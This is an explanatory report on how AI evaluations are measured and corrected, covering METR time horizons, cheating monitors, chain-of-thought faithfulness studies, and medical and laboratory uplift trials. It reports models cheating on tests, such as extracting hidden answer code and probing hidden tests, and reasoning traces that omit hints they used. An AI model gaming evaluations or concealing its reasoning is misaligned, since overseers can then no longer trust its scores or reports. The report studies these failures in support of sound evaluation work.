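METR reads transcripts to correct its time-horizon estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. According to OpenAI's system card, METR also sorted GPT-5's failures into genuine and spurious ones. It identified at least seven tasks that the model never completed and where METR was confident that the failures reflected real limits.

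When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. Human reviewers confirmed 14, which METR counted as failures. METR staff also read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model and identified seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. The table gives the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate.

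| Treatment of the runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks included | 2 h 42 min |
| Cheating counts as failure, seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks included | 3 h 48 min |
| Cheating counts as success, seven faulty tasks removed | 5 h 15 min |

The longest estimate is almost twice the shortest, although all four come from the same model and largely the same runs. Removing the faulty tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, so those tasks made both models look weaker without changing the comparison between them. METR looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, so this correction could hardly have lowered the estimate.

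By June 2026, how evaluators treated cheating mattered far more. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
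|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting a cheating run as a failure is reasonable if the question is what the model did, since it did not complete the task as set. But this may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Discarding these runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which have the most influence on the estimate of a long time horizon. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would be more informative than any rule for scoring the original runs. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so part of the difference between two models' cheating rates may come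 from the test.

Transcripts can also show partial progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each failed all five attempts to write a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, a task that METR thinks would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. Both models therefore score zero, but in one attempt GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got notably further than GPT-5 had.

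### The accuracy of automated readers

Thousands of long transcripts are too many for a team to read by hand, so these findings depend on how well a language model reads them. The model's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags.

| What the automated reader looked for | Flags that people confirmed | Share of known cases caught |
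|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers (AssistantBench) | 87% of 49 | Not measured |
| Attempts to verify results (CORE-Bench) | 100% of 31 | Not measured |
| Wrong details in the final action (τ-bench) | 94% of 36 | Not measured |
| Cheating (METR) | 14 of 27 | 95% |
| Deliberate underperformance (METR) | 0 of 7 | 79% |

The first three rows come from Kapoor and colleagues, who did not measure recall because finding missed cases means reading whole transcripts that the reader did not flag. Their human checks also did not cover the criteria for shortcuts or environmental barriers, so the precision figures may make the finding that agents met a barrier in roughly 40% or more of failed runs look more certain than it is. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed well on the unsupported answers (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two language models can make the same mistakes.

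Only about half of the 27 runs that METR's monitor flagged for cheating involved cheating, but the false alarms did little harm because people reviewed every flagged run. If its recall was 95%, the monitor probably missed no more than one or two cases. However, METR measured recall on cheating it had already discovered in other models, and unfamiliar kinds may be harder to catch. The 79% figure comes from artificial examples of reasoning about deliberate underperformance. All seven runs that the monitor flagged in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning traces were false alarms.

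### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Unlike an action log, a reasoning trace seems to explain how the model reached its answer. If that explanation is accurate, an evaluator can use it to tell whether the model solved the problem or found the answer elsewhere. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems presented such traces ("chains of thought", or CoT) as a way to interpret a model.

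Researchers test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a remark such as one that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model chooses A only when the remark is present, the remark presumably influenced it. The researchers then calculate

mention rate = (replies that mention the hint) / (replies whose answer the hint changed)

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested whether models acknowledge hints that influence their answers to MMLU questions. DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of the cases where the hint affected its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. All three reasoning models tested did so much more often than the ordinary models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But an evaluator who relied on DeepSeek-R1 to mention the hint would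 still have misjudged the source of about two in five hint-influenced answers.

The mention rate also varies greatly with the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A single mention rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with other hints. The low rate for helpful hints is more worrying for a capability test, since a leaked answer is a helpful hint.

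Models can also give misleading accounts of their reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models wrote justifications for answers that came from an unstated bias, and sometimes used clearly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Reasoning models also did this, but less often than other models.

Anthropic ran hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 and found that the models' reasoning traces often didn't mention the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) replicated the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but criticised the design. The questions were supposed to be too hard for the model to answer without the hint, but they were multiple choice, so the model could sometimes guess correctly. It might also solve a question on the second attempt after failing on the first.

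Suppose 40 answers change to the hinted option, but ten would have changed anyway through guessing, and 15 replies mention the hint. The measured rate of mentioning the hint is 15/40, or 38%, while the rate among the 30 answers that the hint changed is 50%. Anthropic tried to correct for guessing in later work, though METR thinks the correction may not always work.

Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness. A trace can leave out an influence and still describe the remaining steps accurately. This defence is more useful to someone checking whether a calculation was sound than to an evaluator who needs to know whether the model did the calculation or copied the result.

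### Clues that require written steps

METR attributes the omissions to the hints being too easy. A model computes each token in one forward pass, a single run through its network. If one pass is enough to understand "the answer is A", the model gains nothing by writing about it. A harder clue might require several steps, some of which the model would have to write down. On this view, the trace should be most informative about work the model can't do without writing out steps.

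To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder ones gives the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model has to count 54 characters and add to get 4,056. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and the open model Qwen3 235B.

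METR judged reasoning traces by two standards. The strict standard required a trace to include a statement that the model used a clue. The relaxed standard also accepted a trace that contained every major step from the clue to the answer. A trace that showed the right numbers being multiplied but included a statement that they came from a dream would meet only the relaxed standard.

Even with complex clues, the models did not reliably meet the strict standard, but they almost always met the relaxed one. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, and found only three in which the trace plausibly met neither condition.

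METR also tested whether another model could tell from the trace if an answer came from a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the final answer, but not the clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. For clues simple enough to need no written reasoning, its detection rate was 99%. Even when a trace does not mention a clue, it may lack the work that a real solution would contain.

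This is encouraging for capability tests, but such a detector would still raise many false alarms if cheating were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 correct answers came from a leaked answer key. At METR's rates, the detector would flag about 99 of them, along with about 376 of the 9,900 honest solutions. Only about one in five flagged solutions would involve cheating, so a person would have to check them before changing the score.

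The experiment was also partly artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that made the models use them. The prompt may also have made the models more likely to discuss the clues. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which uses different tests, gives some independent support. It states that longer traces generally make a model's behaviour easier to detect, and that a monitor with access to the trace does substantially better than one given only the model's actions.

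### Answers without written reasoning

If a model can do something in a single forward pass, its trace may not show that ability. Evaluators can measure it by forbidding written reasoning. METR tested its clues this way, asking each model to answer immediately on 100 variations of each clue. It called the share of correct answers the "no-CoT credence". It classed a clue as trivial if that share was 99% or more, and as requiring written reasoning if it was 1% or less.

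The three clues that METR copied from Anthropic, including the professor's opinion, were trivial for every model. An evaluator who looked for written steps would find little evidence that the models could interpret these clues, even though the models scored close to 100% when they had to answer immediately. For the hardest clues, immediate answers were right at most 1% of the time, but METR had kept only clues that the model could solve at least 95% of the time when free to write. Neither test alone gives a good estimate of what the model can do across all the clues.

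Between these extremes, a model may reach the right answer in only some attempts. METR calls its measure a very rough proxy for how much a model needs written reasoning, because it treats coming up with the right answer as exactly as hard as choosing it over other candidates. The measure also covers only the clues, most of which are much simpler than the mathematics problems they accompany. It does not show how difficult a problem these models could solve without writing anything down.

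A grader who uses a trace to give partial credit might mark a step as missing if the trace contains the correct intermediate result but no derivation. The model may have computed the result without writing out the work, or it may have remembered or guessed it. Asking for that step alone, with new numbers and no room for working, would help to separate these explanations.

### Summaries in place of traces

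All of this assumes that the evaluator can read the full trace. Some developers, including OpenAI, show ordinary users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may omit the evidence an evaluator needs. For the clue about the Latin phrase, that evidence is the character count and the addition of 4,002. From a summary that included only the answer, 4,056, and the fact that the model worked through the problem, an evaluator could not tell whether the solution was real.

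Developers can give selected evaluators more access. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and visible traces for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR's search for deliberate underperformance covered only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, some from an earlier version of the model. METR hoped to examine the traces from all its main tests in future.

Other researchers cannot repeat an analysis of traces that only METR has seen. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its reports before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, published the logs of all their runs, so anyone who doubts their figures for shortcuts or broken environments can apply different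 criteria to the same transcripts.

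## Written tests and results in the clinic and the laboratory

Much of what AI models produce is advice, and its value depends on what someone does with it. For example, a person with a severe headache might ask a chatbot what is wrong and then decide whether to call an ambulance. The model's text is the easiest output to record, and an evaluator can compare it with a doctor's answer in seconds. To find out whether people do better with the model, researchers have to run a trial, randomly assigning some people to use it and others to work without it. They call the difference between the groups "uplift". Two trials from February 2026 measured it, one on medical decisions and one in a biology laboratory. In both, models that did very well on written questions gave people much less help than their scores suggested.

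### Medical advice for the public

The medical trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), comes from an Oxford team whose first author also led the review of 445 benchmarks. The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten scenarios describing someone with symptoms at home. Participants chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

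Three groups consulted a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
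| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best response | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions. Its odds were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a response.

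The first three rows of the table show two separate losses. First, some information never reached the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out something the model needed. In nine of those, the participant never added any more symptoms. The second loss came after the model replied. Even if every right answer participants gave came from the chatbot, they took up a relevant suggestion only about half the time. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of them relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, 38.7% of them relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

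The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a model that lists several conditions has more chances to be correct than a person who lists one or two. The choice of response avoids this problem because everyone had to pick exactly one. The gap was smaller for that choice, at least 12 points on average, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

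### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers often cite MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared the models' scores with the participants' results. Across three models and ten scenarios, the exam score was higher than the participants' score for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for choosing a response in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

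A test whose scores are always too high can still be useful if they rise and fall with the result people care about. The exam scores, however, were largely uncorrelated with how participants performed. Noise may explain some of this, since the set had only six questions about tinnitus and ten about the haemorrhage.

The researchers also tried GPT-4o as a cheaper substitute for participants. It played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use everyday language and not invent symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best response 57.3% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best response or none did.

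For choosing a response, a 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a difference of only 2 to 3 points among real people, depending on the model. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores showed no relationship. Each estimate is rough because it rests on ten scenarios, but these results don't justify replacing the participants with a simulation.

The trial is good evidence that these three chatbots, in an ordinary chat window, did not improve people's decisions about common illnesses. This doesn't show that the models lacked medical knowledge, since they named a relevant condition in nearly every scenario they were given in full. The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone who is really ill might describe symptoms more or less carefully. The models also date from 2024. A newer one might ask better questions and so miss less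 information, though Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The second trial tested how much models help people with physical laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks modelled on a virology workflow. The staff told them what to achieve but not how. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a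 sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did this (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without them. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher rate.

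The secondary outcomes were a little more favourable to the models. Success rates were higher with models in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). No other difference in success on any task was significant, and comparing several tasks in two sets of participants will sometimes produce a significant result by chance. The group with models also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

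After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model because so few people had finished the harder ones. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of a positive effect. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI access had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. Pass-or-fail scoring had hidden this progress, as it hid the progress of the two OpenAI models that failed METR's stargazing task.

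### Written biology tests from the same months

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Each expert answered questions in their own specialty. That result measures the model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave this test and seven other sets of biology problems to novices, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Ten participants had no scientific background, and 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

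Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also taken four of the benchmarks, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

Both studies gave novices access to models of the same generation, so the ratios of 4.16 and 1.42 suggest that models helped much more with written answers than with laboratory work. However, the maximum possible ratio depends on how many people succeed without a model. When 55.3% do, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.8, but on questions that novices nearly always get wrong, a fourfold gain is possible. The core tasks of the laboratory trial are a fairer comparison because so few people finished them unaided that a large ratio was possible, yet none appeared.

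### Explanations for the laboratory result

One possible reason is the users' inexperience. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when a reply is wrong. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, which might have made it easier for a model to identify what had gone wrong. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture, so simply using them more would probably not have helped.

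Specialists also struggle to benefit from AI, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors made only marginally better diagnoses with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the people who used it.

The interface may matter too. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in a chat window. Biologists call this kind of practical skill "tacit knowledge", and some commentators took the trial as proof that it protects against novices misusing AI.

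Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested that reading against the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one task in which participants first chose materials and a method, entirely on a computer, and then worked at the bench. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original study counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to finish the task, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested other items along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method.

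Only 29 people began the bench work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That rate may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, part of the failure came from incorrect advice on a step that required only text. The original count also included false positives, because it accepted any request that included the right items.

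Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 gave much worse advice in response to badly written prompts, a weakness that a benchmark of carefully worded questions would not detect. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

The trial was also too small for the low success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. A longer trial might also have made an effect easier to detect, since people with models were further along at nearly every step when the eight weeks ended.

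A null result from such a trial supports only the fairly narrow claim that novices with a few hours' training, using chatbots from mid-2025 for eight weeks, did not become much more likely to finish this set of tasks. The pooled estimate suggests that an average effect larger than about a 2.6-fold increase is unlikely. Neither result gives an upper limit for what a skilled user, better software or a later model could do.

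### When the user is part of the ability

Whether these losses count as measurement error depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model knows which illnesses cause a given set of symptoms, dealing with a patient who forgets to mention one is an auxiliary demand, like a required answer format. But safely advising the public includes dealing with such patients, so a test of whether a chatbot can do that should count the losses. Doctors learn to ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a chatbot that fails to ask lacks a skill it needs for the job.

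Trials also include a comparison group without AI, which written tests usually lack. A score of 95% on a written test doesn't measure how well people would do with a search engine. In the medical trial, they did better than people using AI. In the laboratory, more than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

For dangerous abilities, the relevant user is the most capable person who might try to cause harm, not the average participant. A trial of ordinary novices could therefore understate the risk even if it measured its participants perfectly. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case.

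### Trials with newer models

Both trials were out of date when they were published. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published 16 months later. The laboratory trial took six months to reach publication, and several of the models its participants used had already been replaced. Four new frontier models came out while that trial was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

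A trial can take place before a model's release if the developer allows it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial comparing a pre-release frontier model with ordinary internet access on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The organisers invited over 7,000 people without specialist knowledge, and 527 usable teams remained after vetting. Recruiting on that scale for every model is difficult.

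Another way to keep up is to compare two models directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the task was a single piece of software work whose result a computer can time, and the gain may not carry over to a laboratory.

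### Written tests as early warning

Written tests that tend to overstate how much a model helps people in practice can still be useful for safety. An evaluator can run one within days of a model's completion. A high score is a reason to look more closely, and a low score is reassuring once the evaluator has ruled out refusals and badly extracted answers as the cause.

Until recently, developers could point out that models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of them, so these tests can no longer rule much out. The METR piece proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the written scores mean, and relying on written tests for models released in between. The laboratory trial occupied a team of four for over a year. Money is not the main obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology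 Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

The plan works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. It also depends on written scores and practical results rising together from one model to the next. The medical trial gives some reason to doubt this, since exam scores there did not predict which scenarios people would get right. Tests closer to practical work may predict practical results better. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because published charts and images may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

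Some developers already combine the two kinds of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only Anthropic, of seven developers, had reported a trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans with a rubric. Even this trial recorded a written output, so a high score would show better planning, not an ability to carry out the plan. An Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a model and its tests) from February 2026 lists both written virology tasks and another uplift trial.

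Anthropic based its later judgments on the whole set of tests, not on one score. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about that model, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1. Looking for disqualifying weaknesses is a sensible response to tests that models otherwise pass, but it depends on evaluators knowing which weaknesses would stop a real project.

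Trial results can also change how people interpret such judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the laboratory results and one another's forecasts. They expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 results suggest that a fivefold uplift is unlikely for the models tested, but they can't show that it is unlikely for the models of late 2026.

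## Tasks with checkable answers and the rest of real work

A benchmark can grade every answer correctly and still mislead, because its designers favour verifiable tasks. Success on these tasks can be checked quickly and reliably, usually with a program that tests, for example, whether a function sorts a list. But much skilled work consists of decisions that a program can't check, such as whether a research question deserves a year of a team's time.

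Take again the invented job in which a program can grade 40% of the tasks and an AI system succeeds at 80% of those. If it succeeds at only 35% of the rest, its success rate over the whole job is

0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.53

A benchmark score based only on the checkable tasks is then 27 points too high for the whole job. Finding the real size of the error requires at least a rough measurement of the work that a program can't grade. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI both published results that help with this.

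### From human timings to a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to express AI ability in terms of how long tasks take people, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An agent then attempts each task six times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the professionals, and a program scores the results.

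METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, if p is the probability that the agent completes a task of length t, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p = 0.5.

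The curve predicts that a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 0.7 will complete 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about one hour. With a smaller β, the curve would be flatter and the two horizons would be further apart.

The four hours are human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

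METR's tasks must be self-contained and precisely specified, with success criteria that a program can apply. METR describes them as "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and goals that no algorithm can score. In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. Their success rate also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program, much as it did when maintainers reviewed code. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

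### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve, using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose almost linearly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

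The human times are uncertain too. METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the long tasks seem shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

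Long tasks are also scarce. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. New models soon solved so many of them that the results depended increasingly on how METR analysed the data. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. By May, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

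### METR's November 2026 update

METR therefore built a harder suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times for the new suite are mostly estimates. They were estimated because timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. The 27-hour figure therefore depends more on expert guesses than earlier horizons did, and an error in those guesses would directly change it.

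METR also added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models still improved on the design task. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Counting only the designs METR would use hides this improvement because the count is zero in both years, just as pass-or-fail scoring hid the novices' progress in the biology laboratory.

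An earlier METR test suggests that checkable tasks can miss poor judgment. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit to its ability. On a separate, open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise. A checkable task can't expose this weakness because its designers have already decided what counts as success.

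METR has since included such work in other evaluations. In September, it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report, and on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026). There are still few judgment tasks, however, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. A suite with hundreds of software tasks and a handful of judgment tasks can give a precise doubling time for software tasks but only a rough impression of performance on judgment tasks.

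### OpenAI's record of delegated research

Companies that use their own agents can also draw evidence from the requests their staff actually make. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
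|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents were far less successful here than METR's horizons would suggest, since a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete well over half of all three-hour tasks. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite.

Averages like these hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. Engineers can test inference code for speed and correct output, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the only thing that makes real work hard for agents.

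OpenAI had explained in September how it judged success, in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent acting as a classifier examined each session and decided whether the task had succeeded. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI counted only tasks whose true outcome it could find, and left out those where the classifier was uncertain.

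If the November figures use the same method, even this measure of real work covers only work with a visible result. Suppose researchers make 1,000 requests, and the classifier labels 322 as successes and 378 as failures but can't label the other 300. The reported success rate is 46%, or 322 out of 700. If agents succeeded at only 20% of the other 300, the true rate would be 38%, and if they succeeded at 60%, it would be 50%. The bias could go in either direction, but tasks whose outcomes a classifier can't determine often need judgment.

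Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and The Rundown AI notes that these choices changed between March and October. Suppose an agent never improves, and completes 60% of one kind of three-hour task and 10% of another. If 26% of requests are of the easier kind, its success rate is 23%. If people learn what the agent is good at and the easier kind rises to 72% of requests, its success rate rises to 46%. Better delegation could therefore, in principle, explain the whole increase that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours.

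That extreme is unlikely, given how much models improved on fixed benchmarks over the same months. Delegation can also hide progress, because people who trust an agent more will give it harder work. OpenAI's September report found that researchers gave agents longer and more high-level tasks over time. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote, so the figures barely cover the parts of research that depend most on judgment.

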